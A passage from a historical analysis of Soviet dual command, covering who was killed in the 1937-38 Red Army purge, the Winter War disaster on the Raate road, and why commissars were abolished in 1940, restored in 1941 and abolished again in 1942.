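Historians have also disagreed about whether commissars were culprits or victims, and Soviet accounts changed over time. Soviet books of the 1940s and early 1950s praised commissars for unmasking traitors. After Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced him in 1956, Soviet accounts portrayed them as victims. The 1965 edition of a short official history of the war said that the repression had struck a fifth of all officers. The 1970 edition added that more than a quarter of the victims had returned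 to the army, and the 1984 edition left the subject out. The American political scientist Timothy Colton, whom Bruz cites, concluded that some commissars helped the purge and some hindered it, while most just tried to survive.

Fear probably made commissars more reluctant to sign unusual orders. A commissar who had watched the police take his predecessor away knew that signing an order made him share responsibility for its result. Commanders also had good reason not to propose such orders.

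### Which generals did the police take?

Zakharov and Sonin studied who the victims were and why they were targeted. They used published collections and archives to compile biographies of the 1,864 people who received ranks equivalent to general in 1935 and 1936, including naval, medical, legal and political staff. By the end of 1939 the state had executed at least 780 of them, or 41.8 percent. Another 28 died awaiting trial, often by suicide or under torture, and two killed themselves during arrest. Up to 161 received prison sentences, and at least 68 of these died in the camps. The police arrested and released at least 117 more, of whom at least 95 returned to the armed forces. The fate of 127 is unknown.

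Higher-ranking officers were more likely to fall victim to the purge. The table leaves out the 20 people who died of other causes before the purge, and does not count as victims those the police arrested and then released.

| Rank or equivalent | Officers | Executed, imprisoned or died in custody | Share of those whose fate is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corps commander and above | 153 | 131 | 87% |
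| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 62% |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 50% |

Zakharov and Sonin then estimated how each characteristic affected an officer's risk, holding the others constant. Ethnic Latvians had a 90 percent chance of becoming victims, against 53 percent for ethnic Russians. Officers who had visited Germany while the Soviet and German armies were cooperating in the 1920s and early 1930s were about 13 percentage points more likely to become victims. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, the civil-war unit to which Voroshilov's circle belonged, were about 12 points less likely. High-level arrests required Voroshilov's approval, and he sometimes saved people he knew.

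Younger officers were in more danger than older ones of the same rank. A 40-year-old had about a 66 percent chance of becoming a victim, compared with about 38 percent for a 60-year-old.

### Does youth mean ability?

Zakharov and Sonin read the age result as evidence that Stalin targeted his most competent officers. If the army promoted people partly for ability and partly for length of service, a division commander of 40 was probably abler than one of 60, who may have risen through seniority. Arresting more of the 40-year-olds would then have removed more of the able commanders.

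This fits the models of dictators and able subordinates that each man had built earlier, so the new paper partly tests their own ideas.

The same study supports this reading with data from the war. Of the 1,107 officers who held general's rank when Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, about a third had been promoted by May 1945. Each extra year of age lowered the chance of promotion by almost two percentage points, and younger generals were also more likely to receive the decorations reserved for successful commanders. The result holds after accounting for the many older generals who were teaching in academies. Youth, which had counted against an officer in 1937, therefore helped him once Stalin needed to win.

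There are several problems with this argument, some of which the paper raises itself.

- Young officers may have looked dangerous for other reasons. Zakharov and Sonin cite research linking youth with rebellion and risk-taking. But that research is mostly about people in their teens and twenties, and the average age in their data was 43, so this alternative seems weak.
- Fast promotion may have rewarded loyalty. Reese writes that most senior officers had risen young during the civil war, a very low-tech war, and owed their rank to their record there and their loyalty to the party. If so, a young general was the party's favourite and not necessarily a better soldier.
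- Other signs of ability give mixed results. Officers who had been majors or higher in the tsar's army ran a greater risk, as did those with higher military education by 1923, but both effects fade in some versions of the calculation. Holders of the Order of the Red Banner, the only Soviet military decoration until 1930, ran no greater risk at all.
- The two groups consist largely of different people. Only a quarter of the 1941 generals had held high rank in 1935. Their careers show that younger generals did better in the war, which doesn't prove that the dead ones would have.

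The paper's introduction also places the promotions in the first year of the war, but the data run to the war's end. This makes the promotions a weaker explanation for the defeats of 1941, because a promotion in 1944 is little evidence of what caused those defeats.

On balance, the data make it fairly likely that the purge removed better officers than chance would have, but they can't show how much better. Reese doubts that Stalin targeted his ablest officers and asks why anyone would. Zakharov and Sonin's earlier models answer that question. Reese also points out that Georgy Zhukov, Ivan Konev and Aleksandr Vasilevsky survived and became outstanding commanders. This objection is weaker than it appears, because many able officers would survive even if they faced a higher risk.

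### Did Stalin believe in the plot?

Peter Whitewood (2012), in *The Red Army and the Terror*, argues that Stalin purged the army reluctantly and from a position of weakness. For twenty years the political police had reported that Whites, Trotskyists or foreign spies were infiltrating the army, and in 1937 a spy scare convinced Stalin that they had succeeded. Cold War historians usually explained the purge as Stalin removing the last people who could block his power. Whitewood objects that this was a terrible time to do it, because the purge badly damaged the army just as Soviet defence spending was rising fast ahead of a coming world war.

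Zakharov and Sonin test a similar idea with a model of a network of generals. A coup needs a certain number of connected generals, and the dictator can arrest only some of the network. If he doesn't know any of the plotters, his best choice is to spread the arrests evenly, so that no large connected group survives. If he knows one plotter, he should arrest the generals connected to that plotter.

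Zakharov and Sonin then matched 6,749 pairs of officers and immediate superiors from service records. The arrests of the two men in a pair were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.05 (1 would mean that they always shared the same fate). Men who had served under Tukhachevsky and his co-defendants were at slightly higher risk in the spring of 1937 and at no clearly higher risk afterwards. The arrest of a past or present commander did raise an officer's risk of arrest by roughly 28 percent at any given time, but being Latvian doubled it. They conclude that Stalin was trying to prevent possible coups rather than responding to a known conspiracy.

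The test is good evidence against the idea that Stalin was following the contacts of men he thought guilty, but much weaker evidence against Whitewood's account. A ruler who believes that spies are hidden throughout his army, but doesn't know who they are, will also spread his arrests widely. He will look for people who fit his idea of a spy, such as officers with foreign origins or trips to Germany, and these traits are among the strongest risk factors in the data. The pattern of victims may therefore be the same whether Stalin acted from sincere fear or calculation.

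The lesson of the purge depends partly on Stalin's motives. A calculating ruler knows roughly what he is giving up when he shoots a good general, but a frightened one thinks he is removing an enemy agent and strengthening the army, so he won't stop as the army loses competence.

### Half the officers, or about one in eight?

Older histories put the purge's victims at up to 50,000 out of about 100,000 officers. Reese, using archival figures, puts the share repressed at no more than 12.5 percent at its worst. Much of the disagreement arises because the figures count different things.

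| Group | What the figure counts | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers of general rank | Executed by the end of 1939 | At least 780 of 1,864 (Zakharov and Sonin) |
| Officers of all ranks | Arrested | More than 9,500 (Reese) |
| Officers of all ranks | Discharged and never reinstated | 24,000 (a Russian count cited by Zakharov and Sonin) |
| Army leaders of all ranks | Discharged, arrested or executed | At least 35,000 (Whitewood) |

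The last two figures are consistent. Reese reports that by mid-1940 the army had taken back nearly a third of the officers it had discharged after their expulsion from the party. Subtracting a third from 35,000 leaves about 23,000.

The old estimate also assumed too few officers. Reese's sources give about 240,000 at the start of 1939. Subtracting the 71,000 who joined in 1937 and 1938, and adding back the 24,000 who had left for good, suggests that the army had roughly 190,000 officers at the start of 1937. By this very rough count, the 35,000 were 18 percent of officers, close to the fifth that the Soviet history gave in 1965, and the 9,500 arrested were 5 percent.

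The purge removed a modest share of the officer corps but a majority of the generals. Local losses also differed widely from the average. In the Transcaucasian military district, each of the seven divisions lost between 14 and 26.5 percent of its officers.

The army replaced the officers it lost, but with less experienced ones. Officers who joined between 1922 and 1937 had typically spent four years at a military school, while nearly 78,000 of those commissioned in 1938 and 1939 had trained for six months or less. The army needed these new officers mainly because it was growing, from 1.3 million men in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941, rather than because of the purge. At the end of 1938 it was short of 73,000 officers, and it would still have been short of about 49,000 if it had kept all 24,000 of those it lost permanently.

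Soviet generals later blamed the purge for much more. Memorial, an organisation that documents Soviet repression, quotes Vasilevsky's view that without 1937 there might have been no war in 1941, because the destruction of the officer corps encouraged Hitler to attack. General Aleksandr Gorbatov, whom the police had imprisoned, called the purge at least one of the main causes of the early defeats. These men knew the army from the inside, but Reese points out that they also had a motive, since blaming a dead Stalin spared the army some of the blame for 1941.

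### Separating the purge from dual command

A commander who hesitated to attack in 1939 may have been waiting for his commissar's signature. He may have feared that the police would treat a failed attack as sabotage, as they could any operational error. Or he may have been commanding a regiment when he had been trained to command a company. Dual command, the purge and the army's expansion all affected him at the same time.

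He might also have hesitated without the purge. The historian Andrei Smirnov's *On the True Causes of the Lack of Initiative among Red Army Commanders* (2011) collects complaints from before it. In December 1935 Tukhachevsky told the army's leaders that Japanese officers who had seen the Red Army thought its commanders couldn't make decisions when a situation changed. At the same meeting Marshal Vasily Blyukher, who commanded in the Far East, described asking a battalion commander during an exercise why he wasn't attacking a plainly exposed enemy. The man replied that he had no order. A junior commander gave the same answer, and when Blyukher told him to go ahead, the neighbouring units did not support him.

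Smirnov blames poor schooling above all. Between 1927 and 1932, at least three-quarters of each year's entrants to military schools had no more than a primary education. He also blames commanders who micromanaged their subordinates, and political officers who did the same even though the army officially had unity of command. In 1934 Gamarnik told political workers that they were fully responsible for everything in their units, from combat training to accidents. Some commanders found this convenient. In May 1937 the political chief of one division reported that commanders were hinting that shooting scores were low because the party organisation had stopped dealing with shooting.

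Inspectors' reports exaggerate faults, because finding faults is an inspector's job, and Smirnov is arguing against a popular view. Even so, his evidence rules out the simplest explanation, that bold commanders became timid in 1937. It also suggests that responsibility could be divided without a commissar's signature. The purge and the signature could still have made an already timid army more timid.

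Better evidence would come from comparing divisions in 1938, when all of them had commissars but some lost twice as many officers as others. If the divisions with heavier losses later trained and fought worse than similar ones nearby, dual command could not explain the difference. Chernavskii (2012), in *To the Question about Mass Political Repressions Influence on Forces Fighting Efficiency*, uses figures at this level on losses in the Leningrad district. The comparison would still need care, because the police may have arrested more people in units that were already in trouble.

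The effects of dual command can be separated from those of the purge by timing. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's decree *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) abolished the 1937 statute on 12 August 1940. Abolishing it did not bring back the officers who had been killed, so any quick improvement in the same divisions could not have come from undoing the purge, though it might have come from that year's other reforms.

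Delay is the easiest cost to isolate. If a division's files record when the commander drafted an order and when the commissar signed it, the time between the two measures the delay, regardless of what had happened to the generals. Lost initiative is much harder to isolate, because a commander who decided not to suggest an attack usually left no record of that decision.

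## How much of the Red Army's failure in Finland was due to dual command?

The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, about a year after the purge of the army ended. The two governments signed a peace treaty on 12 March 1940, and the fighting stopped the next day. Commissars served beside Soviet commanders throughout the war. The first month went very badly, and the government abolished dual command five months after the peace. These facts do not prove that commissars did serious harm, because the same army, with the same commissars, broke through the main Finnish defences in February.

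### A twelve-day plan and a 105-day war

Stalin wanted to push back the Finnish border, about 20 miles from Leningrad, and put a naval base on the Finnish coast, but Finland refused. According to Bozek (1993), in *The Soviet-Finnish War, 1939-1940*, a US Army monograph, Boris Shaposhnikov, the chief of the General Staff, proposed a careful campaign with the army's full strength. Stalin ridiculed the plan and gave the job to General Kirill Meretskov and the forces of a single military district. According to Quist (2020), in *The Winter War (1939-1940)*, a US Marine officer's thesis, Stalin and his senior leaders based all planning on a Finnish collapse within 12 days, although subordinates expected the invasion to take months.

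Four Soviet armies crossed the roughly 800-mile border. The strongest attacked the Karelian Isthmus, a strip of land between the Gulf of Finland and Lake Ladoga, where the Finns had built a belt of fortifications called the Mannerheim Line. Far to the north, the 9th Army was supposed to cut Finland in half. By late December the attacks had stalled on every important front. The Red Army spent January bringing up reinforcements and retraining. On 1 February it began a ten-day bombardment of the Mannerheim Line before breaking through. Finland had to give up more land than Stalin had asked for in the autumn.

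The figures below come from Shults (2025), in *Winter War*, an article by a Russian historian.

| | Soviet Union | Finland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men at the start | About 425,000 | About 300,000 |
| Men in February 1940 | 960,000 | 340,000 |
| Artillery in February 1940 | 11,266 guns and mortars | 944 field guns, 241 anti-aircraft guns |
| Dead and missing | 85,000 to 131,000 | 22,000 to 26,000 |

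On these figures, the Soviets lost between three and six men for every Finn. The Soviet figures vary widely because the lowest comes from wartime unit reports and the higher ones come from lists of names. One such list, which officials compiled between 1949 and 1951, has 39,369 missing men, against 14,043 in the wartime reports. Shults suspects that it includes men who died in the later war with Germany, and prefers a total near 85,000.

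But according to Shults, Shaposhnikov told a meeting in April 1940 that company commanders had not known where their men had gone and had waited for replacements to cover the gap. Supply officers' figures for the size of the army differed from the army's own by 200,000. If commanders were hiding losses, the wartime reports understate them by an uncertain amount.

### The 44th Division on the Raate road

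In early December the 9th Army's 163rd Division captured the village of Suomussalmi, and the Finns then cut its supply routes. The army sent the 44th Division, with nearly 14,000 men, along the Raate road to help. By the end of the month the Finns had destroyed the 163rd, and the 44th was spread along about 20 miles of a single forest road. According to talvisota.fi's *The Battle of Raate Road 1940*, a Finnish division then cut the column into encircled pockets, called *mottis*, and had defeated it by 7 January.

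The Soviet account is preserved in *Tainy i uroki zimney voiny* ("Secrets and Lessons of the Winter War", 2000), a collection of archive documents that A. I. Barsukov and colleagues prepared. Aleksei Vinogradov commanded the division. He reported to Vasily Chuikov, who had taken over the 9th Army about two weeks earlier.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 January, 01:00 | Chuikov orders Vinogradov to attack the Finns blocking the road behind him, starting at 08:00 |
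| 5 January, 23:00 | The army's military council orders the division to break out and bring its equipment |
| 6 January, 03:00 | Moscow orders the whole 9th Army to go over to the defensive |
| 6 January, 14:00 to 16:00 | Vinogradov orders his men to wreck the equipment |
| 6 January, 21:30 | Vinogradov orders a retreat to the border |
| 6 January, 22:45 | The General Staff tells Chuikov that Vinogradov must not leave the enemy even one machine gun |
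| 7 January, 22:00 | Vinogradov reaches the Soviet side |

According to Chuikov, Vinogradov left the breakout to a regimental commander, found a usable track north of the road, and reached the border with 30 men. The division left behind 79 guns, 37 tanks and 280 machine guns. Four in ten of the men who got back had no rifle. A Soviet commission counted 4,674 dead, wounded and missing, while recent Finnish studies put the losses at at least 7,000 to 9,000 men.

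There is little sign that dual command contributed to any of this. The division's commissar, Mizin, was on the other side of the Finnish roadblock with a regiment of secret-police border troops, and he was still missing on 11 January. He probably never saw the order to wreck the equipment, and Vinogradov seems to have commanded alone during the most important hours. Chuikov's reports don't mention a dispute between the two men or an order that waited for a signature.

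But he came out of the forest with Pakhomenko, the head of the division's political department, and two officials from the army's political directorate. If any of them objected to his leaving, Chuikov did not report it.

Orders arrived late for reasons other than dual command. Vinogradov was forward with the regiments while his chief of staff, Volkov, ran the headquarters in the rear. Orders from the army were held up there, and Vinogradov received them late or not at all. The army was also using a code that was no longer secure. Volkov once reported that the road was clear when it was blocked, then sent a supply convoy into the blockage.

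The tribunal met in the open air on 11 January, in front of the division, and took fifty minutes to convict Vinogradov, Volkov and Pakhomenko. A platoon shot them on the spot. On the same day another tribunal condemned the commander and the commissar of a regiment of the 163rd Division, and soldiers shot them in public too. The commissar of the border regiment, Cherevko, died the next morning. He had been travelling with his commander, who was sick and frostbitten and kept begging someone to shoot him. When Cherevko thought they had run into an ambush, he shot the commander, then fired at a lieutenant and at himself.

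Three of the six men executed on those two days were political officers, so commissars were indeed held responsible for their units. On 19 January the high command sent an account of the disaster and the executions to every officer down to platoon commander.

These documents are not neutral. The General Staff had told Chuikov that he would answer personally for the lost equipment, so he had a strong reason to blame Vinogradov. Lev Mekhlis, who co-wrote most of the reports, ran the Political Administration and therefore all the commissars. He was unlikely to report that a commissar had caused the trouble. The lack of any recorded quarrel is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. Moscow had also kept the division on the road after the 163rd was lost. According to The Generals of WWII's *Vinogradov, Aleksei Ivanovich*, the Soviet authorities rehabilitated Vinogradov in November 1990.

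### Rival explanations for December

Bad planning explains much of the failure, apart from any effect of the commissars. Shaposhnikov told the April meeting that the army had gone in with 21 divisions and only fragmentary information about the concrete fortifications on the isthmus, and that the depth of the defences had come as a surprise. By the end it needed 58. Stalin had also put Meretskov in charge of one of the four invading armies, which left no single commander for the whole front, and all four armies took their orders from Moscow.

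The army's doctrine also suited the war in Finland poorly. Chapter seven of the 1936 field regulations devotes twenty-five pages to offensive operations but only a third of a page to attacking fortified areas, which was the army's task on the isthmus. Bozek doesn't think doctrine was the main cause of the failure, though. The regulations required fast, combined attacks by tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft, under commanders who made their own decisions, and in Bozek's view the army was too badly trained to fight this way. The purge had also taught surviving officers not to think for themselves.

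Winter also contributed to the failure. On 3 January an envoy of the defence commissariat reported from the 9th Army that its troops were afraid of the forest and did not ski. They moved along roads in long columns, tied to their guns and carts, and the Finns went round them. He warned that the Finns were preparing to do to the 44th Division what they had done to the 163rd. A week later, the 9th Army's hospitals held 98 wounded and 671 frostbitten men from the 44th.

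Equipment also arrived late. Tank Archives' *Order to the forces of the 9th Army* (2020) translates an order of 29 January, two months into the war, announcing that fur hats had arrived. The order made commanders and commissars jointly responsible for handing them out within 24 hours. Dual command may have done no harm here, since the hats were already late when they were given this task.

It is difficult to separate the effects of the purge from those of the army's rapid growth. Vinogradov, for example, commanded a regiment until February 1938 and a division by January 1939, and either the purge or the growth could have opened the post for him. Bozek argues that the army grew faster than it could train. On 12 January 1940 the high command announced that it had removed five senior officers from their posts, and admitted in the same order that it did not have enough commanders in reserve.

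The case against dual command rests mostly on what officers said afterwards. On 1 April 1940 the Red Army's chief of artillery wrote that a commander could not feel sure of himself, because any subordinate could make trouble over any order by going to the party or its youth league, the special section, or the political instructor or commissar. An inquiry might then start at once. A regimental commander had already written from the front in December that officers were asking and coaxing their men to carry out orders.

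In April, a commission reviewing the war heard that units had held exercises only in warm, fair weather, because a commander who risked his men's health could expect complaints and a reprimand from the political department and the special section.

If that is right, monitoring was partly to blame for poor winter training. This loss of initiative would not be visible in the fighting, because the commander gave it up years earlier, when he decided not to take his battalion out in the snow. It also didn't depend on the commissar's signature. A political deputy who could report a commander for frostbite would have had much the same effect, and so would the special section alone.

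Some evidence suggests that commissars were also useful. On the night of 15 January, a company protecting an artillery command post on the isthmus ran away. Gorbunov, the artillery regiment's commissar, stopped the men and sent them back to their positions. The story comes from a political instructor, who would have been inclined to favor it. Chizhov (2026), in *Party and Political Work in the Red Army's Armored Forces*, finds that political workers in tank units also dealt with supplies, the evacuation of the wounded and crews' complaints about their machines. Some of this work should be weighed against any harm dual command did in Finland, although a political deputy could have done it too.

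### Two victories under dual command

In August 1939, three months before the invasion, a Soviet army that had been through the purge and had commissars beat a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol, a river on the border of Mongolia and Japanese-occupied Manchuria. Its commander, Georgy Zhukov, attacked both Japanese flanks at once with tanks and aircraft and surrounded the force. According to Bozek, Stalin and his high command took the victory as evidence that the purge had made the army stronger.

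| | Khalkhin Gol, August 1939 | Finland, December 1939 | Finland, February 1940 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Victory | Failure | Victory |
| Dual command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Army already purged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preparation | Weeks of build-up | Hurried | About a month of build-up and training |
| Ground | Open steppe | Forest and fortifications | Mostly fortifications |
| One commander for the whole operation | Zhukov | None | Semyon Timoshenko |

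The army had dual command in all three cases, and all three came after the purge, so neither can explain why it failed in one and won in the other two. The two wins also rule out the strongest claim, that an army with commissars, or without its best generals, could not win a modern battle. Planning, preparation and command at the top look more important, since they changed between December and February.

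It does not show that dual command was harmless, because the same loss of fighting strength can matter more in one campaign than in another. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that dual command took away a fifth of the army's fighting strength. The Soviet advantage in men was about 1.4 to 1 in December, and losing a fifth would have cut it to 1.1. In February the advantage was 2.8 to 1, and the same loss would have left 2.3. Timoshenko could still have won easily with that loss, particularly with seven times as much artillery as the Finns.

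The two victories were also the kind of battle in which commissars should do the least damage, because headquarters had prepared both Zhukov's encirclement and Timoshenko's assault in advance. On the Raate road, by contrast, small groups of Finns attacked from the trees along a column many miles long, and a company commander could not safely wait for instructions.

Timoshenko's order of 23 January shows how he worked. Two days earlier, one corps had tried to capture up to eight pillboxes at once, with as many as two regiments. Two companies got into pillboxes, but poor visibility kept the artillery from firing on the Finnish counterattack, and the companies could not hold the pillboxes. Timoshenko told his armies to take one pillbox at a time, with assault groups no bigger than a company, after days of rehearsal if necessary. The front's military council had to approve every such attack in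 advance.

The approvals he added caused delay, but this did little harm when the target was a concrete bunker that would still be there the next week, and he got better artillery support in return. Because the front was barely moving, February 1940 was close to the least harmful time to require a second signature.

Quist draws a different lesson from the same month, that the Red Army could learn quickly. Units trained on mock-ups of Finnish pillboxes, and the army formed ski battalions and gave its infantry more mortars and submachine guns. Dual command prevented none of this. But most of the changes came from Moscow and Timoshenko's headquarters, so they are better evidence that the army could follow new instructions than that its battalion commanders had started to think for themselves.

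Khalkhin Gol has one more weakness as a comparison. The army had exercised in warm, fair weather, and it fought Zhukov's battle in August.

The requirement for a commissar's signature on orders probably contributed little to the failure of December 1939. No evidence from the Raate road shows that it delayed an order or blocked a good one, and the army won both before and after that month with the requirement in place. The wider system of watching and complaining probably did more harm, mainly through its effect on peacetime training, but there is no good way to measure how much.

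### What Stalin and the generals concluded

The party's Central Committee held a meeting of commanders from 14 to 17 April 1940 to review the war. Russian and Finnish editors published the transcript in 1999, and Shults quotes it at length.

Stalin first blamed overconfidence. He said the easy occupation of eastern Poland in September 1939 had spoiled the army, because soldiers had read articles and heard speeches calling it invincible, and no army in history had been. He next blamed the cult of the civil war, which he said was not a real war because it had been fought without artillery, aircraft, tanks or mortars. Commanders who had learned to fight in it still thought they could charge without a bombardment. When Chuikov argued for accurate fire to save ammunition, Stalin told him he had to choose between sparing shells and sparing men.

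He also said that political workers had to understand military matters and could not go on repeating phrases about the party of Lenin and Stalin like a hallelujah. He did not complain that they had too much power.

The criticism of divided authority came from officers. At the commission's session on 13 and 14 April, one speaker said that meetings and democratic persuasion would never produce discipline, and that the army needed "a commander with full powers". Senior officers at the Central Committee's meeting complained of "liberalism and democratism" in the ranks and asked for stricter regulations, harsher punishments and special disciplinary battalions.

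They got most of it. In May Timoshenko replaced Kliment Voroshilov as defence commissar. Voroshilov had defended the commissars' return only a year before. In July the government made absence without leave a criminal offence and set up the disciplinary battalions. On 12 August the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet abolished dual command and made the commissars into political deputies. It said that commissars had already done their main job, that commanders had become stronger in recent years, and that the army needed full unity of command, but it did not cite the defeat in Finland as a reason.

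The official reasons are hard to take at face value. Commanders had hardly become stronger in recent years, since the state had shot hundreds of the senior ones and the high command had complained in January that it was short of replacements. The Presidium could not easily admit that it had been wrong to restore the system in 1937.

In one respect, the army did learn from the war that dual command was harmful. Peacetime commanders had avoided hard training because they feared complaints, and the harm this did became clear only when the army had to fight in the snow.

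For the most part, though, officers used the defeat to win an argument over sole command that went back to Trotsky and Frunze. Commanders had obvious reasons to want sole authority, and they could now point to a lost month. Blaming the commissars was more comfortable than blaming themselves, and much safer than blaming the man who had planned for a twelve-day campaign. Stalin wanted a more disciplined army and had little to fear from generals he had just replaced, so he had no strong reason to refuse.

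The officers may well have picked the right reform, though on thin evidence. But the chief of artillery had complained about the party, its youth league and the special section as well as the commissar, and the August decree dealt only with the commissar. That winter, officers could still expect the special section to question them if their men got frostbite during ski training.

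## Why was dual command restored in 1941 and abolished in 1942?

Unity of command lasted eleven months. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and on 16 July, as German troops fought their way into Smolensk, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet put commissars back beside the commanders of every regiment and division. It removed them permanently on 9 October 1942, when German troops were fighting inside Stalingrad. The army was in desperate trouble on both dates, so that alone can't explain why the government made opposite decisions.

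### The statute of July 1941

The decree came with an eleven-point statute on commissars, and the Tbilisi newspaper Zaria Vostoka (1941) printed both on 18 July. The Presidium said the war had widened political work, so political workers now had to take responsibility for the fighting as well as for propaganda. It said the war had also made the jobs of regiment and division commanders harder, so they needed political workers' help with military matters. The Presidium added that the State Defence Committee, Stalin's small war cabinet, and the commanders-in-chief had asked for the change. Officially, then, those asking for commissars included Timoshenko, who had been defence commissar when the government abolished them and now commanded the western sector.

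The statute gave the commissar duties well beyond helping the commander. He answered equally with the commander for the unit's combat task and for its readiness to fight to the last drop of blood, and both men signed all orders. He had to assist a commander who carried out his tasks honestly and selflessly, a wording that allows that some commanders would not. He had to report unworthy commanders and political workers to the high command and the government. He had to fight cowards, panic-mongers and deserters without mercy, and to work with the Third Directorate, as the army's special sections were then called, to stamp out treason. He also had to encourage initiative and quick wits, and to set an example of courage at the worst moments of a battle.

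In 1918 Trotsky had asked commissars to judge only whether a commander was acting in good faith, and had set a rule for orders that seemed honest but mistaken. The 1941 statute contains no such rule. It doesn't list the grounds on which a commissar could refuse to sign, or set out what the commander should do if he did. A commissar who was equally responsible for the result had good reason to refuse an order he merely thought unwise.

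The decree added the commissar's signature and his equal share of the blame. The army already had political deputies, who could have done nearly everything else in the statute.

### Panic, culprits or help?

The 1941 decree restored dual command in response to a military collapse. Papers Past's *Red Army Control*, a New Zealand newspaper report of 19 July, carried the Presidium's announcement beside cables in which the Germans claimed to be close to Kiev. Tank Archives' *To The Death* (2020) translates an order of 25 July to the troops of the western sector about units that had fled the battlefield out of an "imagined fear" of aircraft and tanks. The order calls these cases isolated, but the high command sent it to the whole sector, which suggests they were more common.

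Dual command seems to have been restored in haste. Officials brought back the two main features of the 1937 statute, joint responsibility and joint signatures, 24 days after the invasion. The new statute required commissars to work with the Third Directorate, but the next day, 17 July, the State Defence Committee abolished the directorate and returned its special sections to the secret police, so the statute was out of date before readers in Tbilisi saw it.

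Weber (1941), in *Why Stalin Has Again Instituted Army Commissars*, an article in an American Trotskyist newspaper, argued that Stalin was trying to regain control of the army after the invasion had briefly paralysed him and left it free to fight without interference. Weber thought commissars might also help Stalin find people to blame if the war went badly. He rejected the usual press explanation, that Stalin feared betrayal, because the Red Army had resisted far better than anyone expected. He predicted that commissars would make it less efficient.

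Stalin was certainly looking for people to blame. On the day of the decree, the State Defence Committee announced the arrest of Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded the Western Front, and several of his subordinates. Pavlov was shot on 22 July. But this weakens Weber's argument, because Stalin had found these culprits without any commissars. Weber, an enemy of Stalin writing from New York, also got some things wrong. He dated the 1940 abolition to the Finnish war itself, and he thought it most unlikely that anyone could really restore the system in the middle of a great war.

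The most charitable explanation is the Presidium's own, that commissars were there to help commanders. Tens of thousands of junior officers had trained for six months or less, and a commissar at headquarters might have steadied them. But the army had also lowered the entry requirements for its political schools before the war, so the commissar usually knew less about tactics than the commander. He could still rally frightened soldiers, chase up the food and keep the commander company, though he did not need to sign orders to do any of that.

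The commissar's signature may have mattered most in surrounded units. In the summer of 1941 the Germans encircled whole armies, and Moscow often could not reach the divisions inside. A commander there who wanted to withdraw or surrender now needed the agreement of his commissar, who had a strong reason to refuse a surrender because Hitler's high command had ordered its troops to shoot captured commissars. This is an inference, since the Presidium gave no such reason, but it would explain why Stalin wanted more than deputies. It also fits both of the beliefs that made dual command worth choosing in the earlier invented example, that officers might betray the ruler and that commissars strengthen the troops' resolve.

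Within months, the government noticed the harm done by giving both commanders and commissars a mandate to be merciless. In late 1941 Stalin, who had taken over as defence commissar, issued an order complaining that they were replacing persuasion with violence. Eastern Front Docs' *Order 0391 About the facts of sybstitution of educational work with repressions* (2023) translates its examples. A lieutenant had killed a Red Army soldier with a revolver for no reason. A colonel had shot a junior sergeant who was slow to get out of a vehicle because of an injured hand. Requiring a commissar's signature on orders could not have prevented either killing, because nobody had written an order.

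### Order No. 227

In the summer of 1942 the Germans advanced to the Volga and the Caucasus. On 28 July Stalin issued *Not One Step Back* (Stalin, 1942), an order that officers had to read aloud to every company. In it he admitted that the country no longer had more men or grain than the enemy. Units had abandoned Rostov and Novocherkassk without serious resistance and without orders from Moscow. Stalin blamed a lack of discipline and said the army should copy what the Germans had done after their own retreat the previous winter.

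Each front was to form one to three penal battalions of 800 men for officers and political workers who had shown cowardice. Each army was to form five to ten penal companies for soldiers and sergeants. The penal units would go to the most difficult sectors. Each army also had to place three to five well-armed units, called blocking detachments, behind its unstable divisions, with orders to shoot panic-mongers and cowards on the spot during a disorderly retreat. Any commander or commissar, from company to division, who retreated without an order from above counted as a traitor.

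Ten weeks before the government gave commanders sole authority, it took away their discretion over when to retreat, the most important defensive decision they had. Under the April 1918 decree, a division commander who wanted to pull back behind a river had to convince his commissar that he was honest. In August 1942 he needed both his commissar's signature and permission from the headquarters above. From October he needed only the permission. If the telephone line was down, the Germans might cross the river before permission arrived.

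### The reasons in the October decree

In its preamble of 9 October, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) translates in full, the Presidium argued that the grounds for the commissar system had completely disappeared. The system had arisen in the civil war from "a certain distrust" of commanders, because the army had taken in old specialists who did not believe that Soviet power would last. Since then, it said, the state had trained new commanders, who had proved their devotion in the war with Germany. Commissars had meanwhile learned about modern war, and some already commanded troops successfully.

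The preamble goes from the civil war to the war with Germany without mentioning that Frunze had already dropped the signature in 1925, or that the government had brought it back in 1937 and 1941. By 1937 few tsarist officers were left to distrust. The Presidium could admit that the party had once distrusted them, but explaining why it had later distrusted its own officers would have been much more awkward.

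The argument that commanders had matured had also been used before. In August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet announced that commissars had fulfilled their basic tasks, but it brought them back eleven months later. The new arguments in 1942 were the evidence from battle and the claim that keeping commissars could become "a drag" on improving the running of the troops and put the commissars themselves in a "false position". The "false position" was probably that of a commissar who was now fit to command a regiment but whose job was to check another man who did.

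*The Change Of Seasons*, a chapter of a US Army history of the eastern front, quotes a shorter version of the decree without the passage about the drag, and concludes that the decree did not blame the system for any harm. That goes slightly too far, because the Presidium conceded that commissars might do harm if they stayed, though it avoided admitting that they already had.

The decree's five clauses made commanders alone responsible for both the military and the political life of their units, abolished the commissars and company political instructors, and replaced them with deputy commanders for political work. They also called for more transfers of able commissars to command posts and gave political workers the same ranks and insignia as everyone else. Commissars had held their own ranks outside the military hierarchy, so giving the new deputies ordinary ranks made it plain that they were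 subordinates.

### What changed Stalin's mind?

The official explanation is loyalty, and it is more credible than the preamble's bad history suggests. By October 1942 Stalin had seen that no general turned his troops on the government, even when the army suffered enormous defeats and the Germans came within sight of Moscow. He could not have known this in July 1941. Khlevniuk's *Stalin and the Generals* (2022) treats the relaxation of political control as part of a wider rebuilding of trust, in which Stalin moved from arresting and executing failed generals to demoting them. Kirill Anderson, whom Carr interviewed in *Stalin and his generals*, notes that the state executed quite a lot of generals in 1941 for leaving their positions. But the generals whom Stalin disciplined for a disaster in Crimea in May 1942 kept their commands in some form and were later promoted.

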